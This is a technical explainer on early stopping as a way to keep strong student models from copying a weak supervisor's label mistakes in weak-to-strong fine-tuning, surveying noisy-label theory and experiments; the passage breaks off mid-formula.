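# Early stopping as a defence against copied supervisor mistakes in weak-to-strong fine-tuning

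## What is weak-to-strong fine-tuning, and what does stopping early mean?

Weak-to-strong fine-tuning means training a capable AI model on answers from a less capable one. Some of those answers are wrong, and the training data does not mark which ones. The capable model can still become more accurate than the model that supplied the answers, but it can also learn to repeat that model's mistakes. How many it repeats depends partly on how long training lasts. Early stopping means halting training before its planned end, in the hope of keeping the gain in accuracy while copying fewer of the mistakes.

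Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the setup at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The less capable model is the *weak supervisor* and the more capable one is the *strong student*. (Theoretical papers usually call the supervisor a teacher.)

Researchers study this arrangement because people may become weak supervisors of language models. Developers steer these models partly through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training reinforces the kind of answer they preferred. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user asked or whether it is safe to run, so the reviewer's judgements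 would contain mistakes that the reviewer could not see.

That situation is hard to study directly, because the people running the experiment could not mark the results either. So researchers use a small model in place of the human and choose tasks whose correct answers they already know. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) still uses this approach, with a small open model standing in for people and a larger one for the systems that people might one day have to oversee.

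The student might do more than imitate its supervisor, because it may have already learned most of what the task requires during pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. If so, the supervisor only has to draw out that ability, and flawed labels might be good enough to do this.

Burns and colleagues note two differences between their experiments and humans supervising a superhuman model, both of which could make the results look too encouraging. First, a future model that has learned from a great deal of human writing would probably be very good at predicting what a human would say, including the errors. Today's large models have had no comparable training in predicting the errors of small models, so a future model may copy its supervisor's mistakes more easily than the students in the experiments do. Second, the pretraining text probably contained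 material close to many of the test tasks, which would make the student's ability easier to draw out than a superhuman ability would be.

### The procedure

Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training that adapts a pretrained model to a particular task. A weak-to-strong experiment involves three such rounds and a comparison:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on *true labels*, meaning the correct answers. This model becomes the weak supervisor.
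2. Run the supervisor on fresh examples and record its predictions. These are the *weak labels*, right and wrong alike.
3. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the strong student, and it never sees a true label.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its performance is the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of what the student could have done with correct supervision.

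The experimenter then scores the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model against true labels on a test set that none of them trained on.

Much of the original work used yes-or-no tasks. Burns and colleagues converted 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as science, ethics and sentiment, to this form. A multiple-choice question, for example, becomes several examples, each pairing the question with one candidate answer and asking whether that answer is correct. They balanced the two classes so that guessing gives 50% accuracy. They also ran the procedure on chess puzzles, where the model has to produce the best move, and on the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which predict which of two replies a person would prefer.

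The second step uses fresh examples because a supervisor that labelled its own training examples could reproduce many of the true labels it was trained on, and few of its characteristic mistakes would reach the student. Modern networks can typically fit every training example perfectly, even when there are millions, according to the chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning* in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning. Burns and colleagues avoid this problem on the language tasks by splitting each dataset in half. The supervisor trains on one half and labels the other, and examples that share a question or a premise always stay in the same half. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also keep separate training data for the two models in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the Anthropic project. They add a second test set of different or harder material to check whether a gain carries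 over.

### Performance gap recovered

The usual score for the student is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR. It expresses the student's improvement over its supervisor as a share of the improvement that true labels would have given:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly and the larger model reaches 90% when trained on true labels, a gap of 30 percentage points. A student that reaches 75% after training on weak labels has gained 15 of those points, so its PGR is 15/30, or 50%. PGR is zero if the student only matches its supervisor and 100% if it matches the 90% ceiling. It is negative if the student does worse than the supervisor, and it can exceed 100% if the student beats the ceiling.

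Points of PGR and points of accuracy are easy to confuse when comparing methods, but in this example one point of accuracy equals about 3.3 points of PGR. If the ceiling were only 62%, one point of accuracy would equal 50 points of PGR, and ordinary noise in the test score could change the result greatly. If the supervisor and the ceiling model scored the same, PGR would be undefined. The open-source research group EleutherAI set aside four of its 25 datasets for roughly this reason, since supervisor, student and ceiling model all scored almost perfectly on them. EleutherAI also computes PGR from the area under the ROC curve instead of accuracy. This area is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. PGR figures from different groups are therefore not always directly comparable.

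### What happens during training

Fine-tuning proceeds in small steps. At each step, the model makes predictions on a batch of examples, a loss function measures how far those predictions are from the labels, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. An *epoch* is one full pass through the training examples. In the chess experiments, the student trained on 50,000 puzzles in batches of 32, so an epoch took about 1,560 steps, and training ran for five epochs. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the model at one step. Anyone who saves checkpoints can later use the student as it was at, say, step 900.

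A *held-out validation set* is a group of examples that the experimenter keeps out of training and uses to compare checkpoints. It should be separate from the test set, because scores are noisy and the checkpoint that scores best on a set of examples often does so partly by luck.

A *hard label* is a single answer, such as "yes" or a particular chess move. A *soft label* is a set of probabilities, such as 70% yes and 30% no, so it also records the supervisor's uncertainty. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for the language tasks and for reward modelling. For chess, they used hard labels, taking the move that the weak model rated most likely.

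### Two kinds of overfitting

In ordinary machine learning, a model overfits when it fits its training examples so closely, including their accidental details, that it performs worse on new ones. In the extreme case, it memorizes the training set. Overfitting usually takes repeated passes over the same data, and a larger training set usually reduces it, because there is more to memorize and each accidental detail has less influence.

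A strong student can do this too, but it can also learn the rule behind its supervisor's mistakes. For example, a supervisor might tend to mark an answer as correct whenever it shares many words with the question. The student might only memorize that one particular wrong answer in the training set is labelled "yes", which would have little effect on anything else. But if it learns the word-overlap rule, it will repeat the supervisor's mistake on questions that neither model has seen.

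A student can learn the rule without seeing any example twice. Burns and colleagues therefore argue that it could begin to overfit to its supervisor in less than one epoch, with its accuracy on true labels getting worse even though it has memorized no individual example. EleutherAI also distinguishes memorizing examples from learning the rule, and points out that PGR is measured on a separate test set, so a low PGR can reflect faithful imitation of the supervisor on new inputs. Researchers use "overfitting" loosely, however. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the general tendency of strong students to fit erroneous weak labels. *Weak-label memorization* is a convenient name for that broader tendency, whether the student memorizes single examples or learns the rule behind them.

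More data is no cure for imitation of this kind, and the loss function shows why. Take one yes-or-no question for which the supervisor's soft label gives probability *p* to "yes", while the student gives it probability *q*. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is

−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*).

Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to *q* to zero gives *q* = *p*, so the student's loss on this question is lowest when the student's probability equals the supervisor's. The true answer does not appear in the expression for the loss, so this holds whether the supervisor is right or wrong.

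Suppose the supply of weakly labelled questions is unlimited, the student is flexible enough to represent the supervisor's function, and training continues until the loss can fall no further. The student then gives the supervisor's answer to every question. In the example above, its accuracy would be 60%, the same as the supervisor's, and its PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues make this point about unlimited data. Under plain fine-tuning, any gain over the supervisor therefore depends on the student not fully learning to match the supervisor's answers, which is what the loss function rewards. Real training leaves room for such a gain because it uses limited data and few epochs.

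The argument applies only to mistakes that can be predicted from the input, such as the word-overlap mistake. Randomly flipped labels follow no rule that the model could learn.

### Stopping early, and by which labels

Early stopping is a long-established remedy for ordinary overfitting. The lecture course Introduction to Machine Learning describes the usual method. The developer splits the available data, for example two to one, and trains the model on the larger part. They check its error on the smaller part at intervals and save the parameters whenever that error improves. When the error has not improved for a set number of steps (the "patience"), they stop training and go back to the saved parameters. The method needs little extra computation, works with almost any model and combines easily with other remedies.

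Early stopping is appealing in the weak-to-strong setting because, in some of Burns and colleagues' runs, the student's accuracy on true labels rose and then fell. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes excessive training as a slow return toward the supervisor's level of error, and *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes early stopping as halting the student before it fully absorbs the supervisor's errors. This report uses *useful window* for the span of training in which stopping would give a better student than continuing to the end. A run has no useful window if accuracy rises until the last step.

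Finding the window is harder in weak-to-strong training because the textbook method relies on a validation set with trustworthy labels. The experimenter can choose the checkpoint in two ways.

*True-label stopping* picks the checkpoint that scores best against true labels. Burns and colleagues call this "cheating" because the setup assumes that nobody has true labels for the task. It is still useful for estimating how much a perfectly timed stop could help. The estimate can be slightly too high, since Burns and colleagues caution that noisy evaluations may have slightly inflated their best accuracies.

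*Weak-label stopping* picks the checkpoint that agrees best with the supervisor on held-out examples. A developer could follow this rule in practice, because the supervisor can label as many validation examples as needed. Burns and colleagues used it in their main language experiments, but trained for a fixed number of epochs in their chess and reward-modelling experiments. EleutherAI also uses it. It uses true labels to train the supervisor and score the final test, and weak labels to train the student and choose when to stop.

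The two rules can give different results because a validation set labelled by the supervisor contains the supervisor's mistakes. In an invented example, the supervisor labels 100 held-out yes-or-no questions, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. The ceiling is again 90%.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the supervisor where it is right (of 60) | 52 | 58 |
| Matches the supervisor where it is wrong (of 40) | 17 | 30 |
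| Agreement with weak labels | 69% | 88% |
| Accuracy on true labels | 75% | 68% |
| PGR | 50% | 27% |

When a student contradicts a mistaken supervisor on a yes-or-no question, the student must be right. The earlier checkpoint therefore answers 52 + 23 = 75 questions correctly, and the later one answers 58 + 10 = 68. True-label stopping would select the earlier checkpoint, but weak-label stopping would select the later one because it counts each of the 30 copied mistakes as a success. The developer would then lose 23 points of PGR, and the validation score would not show the loss.

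## Why might a network learn the task before it learns wrong labels?

Early stopping can help only if the student gets better at the task before it copies most of its supervisor's mistakes. The main reason to expect this order is older research on *noisy labels*, meaning training data in which some labels are wrong. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, cite that research when they stop the student early in their mathematical model of weak-to-strong training. But most of the older research concerns image classifiers trained from random parameters on labels that the experimenter changed at random. The evidence is weaker for a pretrained student learning from another model's mistakes.

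### Experiments with randomly wrong labels

In a typical experiment, researchers take a dataset with correct labels, replace a known share of the training labels with random ones, train a network on the result and test it against true labels. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues did this in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), using MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They corrupted 20% to 80% of the training data. Accuracy on validation images peaked before the networks had fitted the training labels well, then fell as they fitted the random ones.

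Arpit and colleagues also measured how complicated the learned function was throughout training. For each image, they searched for a tiny change to the pixels that would alter the network's answer. Such changes are easier to find when the boundaries between classes are more convoluted. The share of images with such a change rose sharply as the network moved from learning the real pattern to fitting the random labels, so fitting those labels required a more complicated function.

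"A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks" reports another experiment, in which a network was trained for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points. On real data, the network got many images right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. On random data, images differed much less in how often the network got them right. This suggests that real data contains simple patterns that a network reliably learns in its first pass.

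In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random and trained ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, on the result. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, as one would want a strong student to do when its supervisor is wrong. Later it switched to predicting the wrong labels.

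They also developed a training method that keeps the network close to its own early predictions. With 40% random label noise, this method reached 89.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.9% for ordinary training. The difference roughly indicates how much late memorization lowers accuracy, although the method may help in other ways too. The finding remains influential, and *ChronoSelect* (2025) describes many methods that treat examples with a consistently small loss as probably correctly labelled.

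### How gradients add up

At each training step, every example in the batch contributes a *gradient*, which measures how the loss on that example would change if each parameter changed slightly. The training algorithm adds the gradients together and moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the total loss. Chatterjee (2020) argues in *Coherent Gradients* that this addition explains why networks learn common patterns first.

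His thought experiment has two training examples, *a* and *b*. The network can improve on *a* in two equally effective ways, one of which also improves *b*, and the same holds for *b*. If *g*ₐᵦ is the gradient component that helps both examples, and *g*ₐ and *g*ᵦ are the components that help only one, the total is

*g* = *g*ₐ + 2*g*ₐᵦ + *g*ᵦ.

When the gradients of two examples share a component, that component is added twice in the total gradient, so the parameters move further in the direction that helps both examples. For a small step, the fall in total loss is proportional to the squared length of the total gradient. That squared length is proportional to *m*² if *m* gradients of equal length all point the same way, but only to *m* if they are at right angles to one another. A thousand examples whose gradients agree therefore reduce the total loss a thousand times as fast, at first, as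 a thousand whose gradients are at right angles.

Correctly labelled pictures of a 7 mostly agree in this sense. If random errors label one 7 as a 2 and another as a 5, those two examples have little in common that would help the network fit both labels. The network has to fit each one separately, using details of that picture, which takes longer.

Chatterjee tested the idea on 60,000 MNIST images by shuffling the labels of 25%, 50%, 75% or all of them. The network eventually fitted every version perfectly, but it learned the correctly labelled examples faster. With 25% or 50% of the labels shuffled, most of the reduction in loss came from the correct examples at first and from the corrupted ones later. With 75% shuffled, this crossover did not appear. The gradient measurements used samples of only 400 examples and 600 weights, and Chatterjee describes one follow-up comparison as only somewhat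 significant. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) later reported that the gradients of correctly labelled examples were more closely aligned with one another than those of wrongly labelled examples.

For yes-or-no tasks, Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, give a more exact account. Suppose the network assigns probability *f* to "yes", and the label *y* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The example's gradient is

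(*f* − *y*) ∇*h*,

where *h* is the network's raw score before conversion to a probability, and ∇*h* describes how that score responds to each parameter. Similar inputs have similar ∇*h*, whatever their labels. A wrong label reverses the sign of (*f* − *y*), so a wrongly labelled example pushes the parameters in almost exactly the opposite direction from its correctly labelled neighbours. The two groups partly cancel out, and the larger group determines the direction of training.

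Suppose a network is trained on 100 very similar questions whose true answer is "yes", but random errors have changed 40 of the labels to "no". If the network gives "yes" a probability of *q*, each correct label pushes *q* up with strength 1 − *q*, and each wrong label pushes it down with strength *q*.

| Probability of "yes" (*q*) | Push from 60 correct labels | Push from 40 wrong labels | Ratio |
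|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30 | 20 | 1.50 |
| 0.55 | 27 | 22 | 1.23 |
| 0.60 | 24 | 24 | 1.00 |

At the start, the net push towards "yes" is 10. It would be 50 if all the labels were correct, so the network moves in the right direction at a fifth of that speed. As *q* rises, the correct labels push less because the network's output gets closer to them, while the wrong labels push more. The two groups balance at *q* = 0.60.

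At that point the network answers "yes" to all 100 questions and is right every time, even though only 60 of its labels are right. It can reduce the training loss further only by telling the 40 wrongly labelled questions apart from the other 60. Since the errors are random, it can do this only by using accidental details of individual questions. Memorization starts here, and in this simplified case this is also the best time to stop training.

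Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin observed the same pattern when they trained a network to tell 7s from 9s in MNIST with 40% of the labels wrong. The ratio between the gradients from the correctly and wrongly labelled examples started at about 1.5 and fell to about 1 by the time test accuracy peaked. Until then, the network's predictions matched fewer and fewer of the wrong labels. Their proof assumes that the two groups' gradients point in exactly opposite directions during this phase, which is only approximately true of real networks.

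The margin is much larger when there are many classes, because random errors are spread over all the wrong ones. Their formula gives a starting ratio of about 13.5 for a ten-class task with 40% wrong labels, compared with 1.5 for a two-class task. Many weak-to-strong experiments use yes-or-no tasks and so have the smaller margin, because even random mistakes can only fall on the one wrong answer.

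Liu, Razavian and colleagues proved that even a linear classifier goes through the same two phases when it learns to separate two high-dimensional clouds of points, so the effect doesn't require a deep network. Their theorem assumes that each label is redrawn at random with some fixed probability below 1, which leaves most labels correct. It also requires the number of dimensions to be slightly below the number of examples, and the clouds to be tight enough. The classifier first gets better at predicting the true classes of the wrongly labelled points, but eventually memorizes all the wrong labels. It can memorize them because a high-dimensional space contains many directions unrelated to the task, which the classifier can use to fit individual points.

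### What Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak proved

The best-known theoretical argument for early stopping with wrong labels comes from Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*. Their theorem makes these main assumptions:

- The inputs form *K* tight clusters of roughly equal size. Every input lies within a small distance ε of its cluster's centre, and all inputs in a cluster have the same true label. One class may cover several clusters.
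- At most a share ρ of the labels in each cluster are wrong. The classes are numbers between −1 and 1, and ρ can be no larger than δ/8, where δ is the smallest gap between two classes.
- The network has one sufficiently wide hidden layer, starts from random weights and learns by gradient descent on the squared error.

Under these conditions, the network very probably reaches a point where it gives the true label to every input near a cluster centre, including the training examples with wrong labels. This takes at most about *K* steps, up to factors that depend on how distinct the clusters are. The weights also stay close to their starting values, moving a distance that grows roughly with the square root of *K* and does not depend on the size of the network.

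A second theorem shows why fitting the wrong labels takes longer. Suppose two inputs lie within ε of each other but have labels that differ by δ. A network normally gives nearly identical inputs nearly identical outputs, so to fit both labels, its weights must change enough to magnify the tiny difference between the inputs. Li and colleagues prove that the weights must move a distance of at least the order of δ/ε from their starting point. Even one wrong label in a tight cluster requires this. Early stopping works in their model because it ends training after the weights have moved far enough to learn the clusters, but before they have moved far enough to fit the wrong labels.

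The theorem guarantees only a modest tolerance for errors. With two classes at −1 and 1, the gap is 2, and the theorem allows a quarter of the labels in each cluster to be wrong. With ten evenly spaced classes, it allows less than 3%. In practice, networks tolerated many more errors. Li and colleagues trained a four-layer network on 50,000 MNIST images after assigning random labels to half of them. With early stopping, the network's answers matched the true labels on nearly 100% of the training images. After 200 epochs, it had fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly and matched far fewer of the true ones.

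Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin object that the clustering assumption requires several correctly labelled examples at practically the same location as each wrongly labelled one, and that real datasets often lack them.

For weak-to-strong training, the limit on errors within each cluster seems even more important. The theorem allows errors that aren't random, but they must be a small minority *in every cluster*. A supervisor could be right on 75% of questions overall and still be wrong about nearly everything in some clusters. For example, false answers that share many words with the question could form a cluster. If the supervisor has marked almost all of them as correct, the wrong label is the majority label there, and by the same reasoning about gradients, one would expect the student to learn it early, along with the rest of the task.

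Pretraining might help, because it changes which examples the network treats as similar. Chatterjee points out that similarity depends on the network's current parameters. In a randomly initialised network, it mostly reflects superficial features of the input, such as which pixels are dark. A pretrained student might instead group a false answer with other false answers, most of which the supervisor labelled correctly, so the mistakes would again be a minority within their group. Whether this happens depends on how the student represents the task, and the noisy-label theorems do not cover this.

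### When mistakes depend on the input

*Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019) pointed out that controlled experiments had used only artificial label errors, so nobody had verified their findings in the same way for real errors. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (2020) showed that real errors can be quite predictable. It used Clothing1M, one million shopping images whose labels come from the surrounding text. If the errors depended only on the type of garment, no network could predict which individual images had wrong labels, and its answers would disagree with at least about 38% of held-out labels. A network trained on half a million of the images disagreed with only 16%, so it had learned something about the errors that carried over to new images. A student does the same when it learns the rule behind its supervisor's mistakes.

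Chen and colleagues also created input-dependent errors for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained a network on the true labels, averaged its predictions over all of training, and found the images for which it gave the most probability to a wrong class. They then relabelled those images as that class. These errors are closer to a weak supervisor's than random label flips are, because they involve classes that a network tends to confuse.

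These errors were easier for a new network to fit than the same number of random errors. Test accuracy still peaked before the network had memorized all the training labels, but the peak was much lower. Accuracy also fell less between the peak and the end of training, so there was less to gain from stopping at the right moment. On MNIST, test accuracy started to fall very early in training. The comparison may be somewhat too pessimistic for weak-to-strong training, because the network that made the errors was not deliberately weaker than the one learning from them. The same images might not be hard for a stronger student to classify.

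Human errors also appear to be harder for a network to avoid learning than random ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared training ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 images labelled by people with training on labels containing artificial errors at the same rate. Learning from the human labels was harder, which the paper attributes to people making mistakes on ambiguous or misleading images. Those images contain features that suggest the wrong answer, so a network can learn to associate the features with the error.

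### Pretrained language models

With pretrained language models, the results depend heavily on the kind of error. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) studied BERT, an early pretrained language model, as it learned from data with some wrong labels. BERT quickly learned the general pattern, then entered a long "settling" phase in which it predicted the true labels even for mislabelled examples. It began memorising the wrong labels only after this phase, whereas a pretrained image network began memorising them immediately. The paper attributes BERT's resistance mostly to its pretraining and concludes that the exact stopping point matters less for models like BERT.

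The fine-tuning method may also matter. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which methods that train only a small number of parameters were generally more robust than full fine-tuning when 20–60% of labels were wrong. The suggested reason is that these methods leave the model less capacity to memorize individual errors. Limited capacity would protect less against errors that follow a simple rule, such as word overlap, because the rule takes little capacity to learn.

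*NoiseBench* (2024) gives a much less encouraging result for real label errors in named-entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and organizations in a text. Its imperfect labels come from several sources, including crowd workers, automatic labelling methods and large language models. Models memorized simulated errors only after a delay, but they began memorizing the real errors from every source immediately.

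This result is probably the closest of the noisy-label results to weak-to-strong fine-tuning, because some of the wrong labels came from another language model. It suggests that the long settling phase may not exist for a supervisor's mistakes. Accuracy on true labels could still peak before the end of training, but even the best checkpoint would already have copied some of the errors. Pretraining does not seem to cause the rapid memorization. In a repeat of one crowd-labelling experiment, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, overfitted to the wrong labels even when trained from random initial weights.

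Recent work also disagrees about the order of learning in simpler settings. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained networks on arithmetic problems with some wrong answers and found that they fitted the wrong answers before the right ones, with a similar order on MNIST. Both experiments used the entire dataset for each training step, and the paper argues that an individual wrong label can then produce a larger gradient than a correct one. Ordinary fine-tuning uses small batches, so the result may not carry over. The result is still a problem for the gradient-agreement explanation, because Chatterjee expected that mechanism to be easiest to see with large batches.

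*Reason to Rote* (2025) found the usual order, with the task learned first and the wrong labels later, in language models trained on reasoning tasks. One task was addition, with some wrong training answers such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first learned to add, and gave the correct sum even for problems whose training answer was wrong. They memorized the wrong answers later. But by the end of training they were also almost perfectly accurate on new problems, because they had memorized the errors as isolated exceptions. Early stopping could therefore have improved their accuracy very little.

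## Is stopping early always necessary?

A student ends up copying its supervisor if it has unlimited weak labels, enough flexibility and enough training. Stopping early removes only the last condition. In a mathematical analysis by Medvedev and colleagues, which studies networks whose first layer is random and fixed, the student has to stop early to beat its supervisor. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) attributes this to the student training on the whole distribution of weakly labelled inputs instead of a finite sample. Other analyses limit the number of labels or the student's ability to fit mistakes, and in some of them the student beats its supervisor even at the end of training.

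### Easy signals, hard signals and label correction

Oh and colleagues study a yes-or-no task on artificial images made of three patches. Two patches carry signals that reveal the class, and the third contains random noise. For a given class, an easy signal always looks the same, while a hard signal can be either a certain pattern or its exact negative. Some images have only easy signals, some only hard signals, and some one of each.

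The supervisor is a linear convolutional network. It applies the same weights *w* to every patch and adds up the results:

*f*(*x*) = *w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + *w*·*x*₃.

If the supervisor's weights respond positively to a hard pattern, they respond equally negatively to its negative, so the two responses cancel out over the dataset. Oh and colleagues prove that the supervisor is right on exactly half of the hard-only images, whatever its weights. The student is a two-layer network with ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, so one filter can detect the pattern and another its negative without the two cancelling. Two filters per class are enough for a perfect score.

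A further theorem shows that a supervisor trained on true labels gets nearly every image with an easy signal right, so almost all its mistakes are on hard-only images. Images with both signals get correct labels because of the easy signal, and the student can use them to learn the hard signal, which the supervisor could not learn. Once the student has learned the hard signal, it gives the true answer even on training images that the supervisor labelled wrongly. This effect is called *label correction*.

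Early training moves the student towards the truth because more hard patches have correct labels than wrong ones. Suppose that 100 images include 40 with only easy signals, 30 with only hard signals and 30 with both. The mixed images contain 30 hard patches, all with correct labels. The hard-only images contain 60 hard patches, and the supervisor mislabels about half of them. In total, about 60 hard patches have correct labels and 30 have wrong ones. The theorems require a larger margin, with mixed images outnumbering hard-only ones by a large constant factor.

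What happens later depends on the amount of data. When data is scarce, the student fits its training labels mostly by memorizing the noise patches, which differ from image to image. Oh and colleagues prove that it then fits all the weak labels, with one of two results on new images. In *benign overfitting*, it has still learned the hard signal and makes far fewer errors than its supervisor. In *harmful overfitting*, it has not learned that signal well enough. Which of these occurs depends on the ratio

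*n* *p*² *h*⁴ / (σ⁴ *d*),

where *n* is the number of weak labels, *p* the share of images with both signals, *h* the strength of the hard signal, σ the strength of the noise and *d* the number of dimensions in a patch. Above one constant the overfitting is benign, and below another it is harmful. In the harmful case, the student's error is at least 0.12 times the share of hard-only images. The supervisor's error is about 0.5 times that share, so the theorem does not rule out a partial gain.

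When data is abundant, the student learns both signals before it memorizes the noise. Oh and colleagues prove that there is then a stopping time at which the student gives every training image its true label, including the images the weak supervisor labelled wrongly, and is almost perfectly accurate on new images. The theorem covers only the student stopped at that time. Experiments show that accuracy later falls, but Oh and colleagues leave proving this as an open problem.

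Their explanation for the fall resembles the one for randomly wrong labels, in which the balance of gradients changes during training. Once the student has fitted the correct labels, the gradients from wrong labels on hard-only images may outweigh those from the correct labels, and the student starts to forget the hard signal.

The simulation used 2,000 dimensions and the same 40/30/30 mix of images as in the count above. The supervisor trained on 5,000 true labels and reached 85.1% accuracy, almost exactly what it would get by guessing on 30% of the images. Students with 50 filters per class then trained on three numbers of weak labels, for 2,000 epochs in the two smaller runs and 10,000 in the largest.

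| Weak labels | Early in training | By the end of training | Theorem or observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Training accuracy rises faster than test accuracy | Fits every weak label, with test accuracy near the supervisor's | Theorem (harmful overfitting) |
| 2,000 | Training accuracy rises faster than test accuracy | Test accuracy exceeds the supervisor's | Theorem (benign overfitting) |
| 20,000 | Test accuracy rises faster and becomes nearly perfect | Test accuracy has fallen while training accuracy has risen | Theorem for the early gain, observation for the fall |

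With these settings, the ratio above is about 0.5 for 75 labels and 13.5 for 2,000, which fits the predicted change from harmful to benign. Stopping early clearly mattered in only one of the three runs, the one with 20,000 labels. Oh and colleagues report that, after the early phase, accuracy in this regime often settles at or below the supervisor's level.

Another experiment tested the idea on altered MNIST digits. The digits 4 to 9 were dimmed to 2% of their brightness to make them hard signals. The borders were filled with noise, and the images were joined in pairs of two even or two odd digits. The task was to classify each pair as even or odd. The supervisor, a small network with one hidden layer, learned from 500 true labels. The student was a larger convolutional network that trained for 300 epochs.

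| Weak labels | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06% | 84.62% | −1.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.93% | 88.34% | +2.41 |
| 1,500 | 86.42% | 88.46% | +2.04 |
| 2,000 | 86.69% | 87.44% | +0.75 |
| 2,500 | 85.86% | 86.55% | +0.69 |

The rise and fall match the theory, but the evidence is weak. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the student's standard deviation was between 1.2 and 4 points, as large as most of the differences. The comparison is also between amounts of data rather than checkpoints, so it gives no estimate of how much stopping early would have helped.

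These results may not carry over to language models, because these students start from random parameters rather than pretrained ones. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* accepts that students like these can beat their supervisors without pretraining, but argues that the effect is reliable in practice because of pretraining.

### Fitting every weak label and still generalizing

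*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) uses a weaker supervisor than Oh and colleagues do, one barely more accurate than a coin flip. The supervisor and student are both linear classifiers on fixed features, which represent what each model learned during pretraining. Training finds the smallest weights that reproduce every training label exactly, so the student never stops early. Gradient descent reaches the same weights if it starts from zero. The student could also imitate its supervisor perfectly, because its features include all of the supervisor's.

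Wu and Sahai prove that, with enough weak labels, the student's error on new inputs nevertheless tends to zero as the problem grows. They write its score on a new input as λ times the true signal plus random noise of standard size. Its accuracy is then

1/2 + arctan(λ)/π,

which is 53% when λ is 0.1, 75% when it is 1 and 97% when it is 10. Each weak label contains only a little information about the true signal, but that information is consistent across examples and accumulates. The student can fit the remaining, misleading part of the labels by putting a tiny weight on each of a very large number of minor features. These weights have little combined effect on a new input.

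This depends on strong assumptions about the features:

- The student has far more features than weak labels.
- A small group of features varies much more than the rest, and the true answer depends on a single direction within that group.
- The supervisor's prominent features are a subset of the student's prominent ones, and its minor features are a subset of the student's minor ones. The true direction stands out more in the student's features.

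If the supervisor and student have identical features, the theorem's conditions for going from near-guessing to near-perfect accuracy contradict each other. The theorem also limits the number of weak labels. Wu and Sahai adopt this limit for technical reasons but believe it is essentially tight. In their simulations, where the supervisor had 50 true labels, the student's accuracy rose gradually with more weak labels instead of jumping to 100%. They expect real tasks to behave more like this, since the true answer rarely depends on just one prominent direction.

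The assumption about minor features matters most when the supervisor makes systematic errors. Wu and Sahai expect, but do not prove, that a student given enough weak labels will imitate its supervisor if the direction behind the supervisor's mistakes is moderately prominent in the student's features. Word overlap could be such a direction, since a language model may represent it clearly even though it is the wrong basis for an answer. Wu and Sahai also expect imitation once weak labels greatly outnumber features.

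*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows that a smaller gain is possible even when both models have the same features. The supervisor and student are linear regressions with *p* coefficients, and the student trains to convergence on *m* weak labels. If *m* is at least *p*, the labels determine every coefficient, so the student copies its supervisor exactly. If *m* is smaller, the student keeps only part of the supervisor's solution. It tends to keep more in directions where the inputs vary a lot and less in the others, where much of what the supervisor learned can be noise.

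In one simulation with 400 coefficients, the student was worse than its supervisor with fewer than about 17 weak labels and better with more, although with 400 or more it would have copied the supervisor exactly. A shortage of labels can therefore limit how much the student copies its supervisor's mistakes, as stopping early does. The paper cites a study by Busbridge and colleagues as evidence of a similar pattern in language models. In that study, adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage.

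### Students that cannot fit the mistakes

In the analyses above, the student can fit every wrong label. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) instead considers a *robust* student, meaning one that usually gives the same answer to neighbouring inputs, such as paraphrases of the same text. It also assumes that wrongly labelled inputs have many correctly labelled neighbours. To copy a mistake, the student would therefore also have to get the correctly labelled neighbours wrong.

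For inputs that share a true label, their theorem limits the student's true error to at most

*E* + α(1 − 3*c*/2) + 2α*r*/(1 − 2α).

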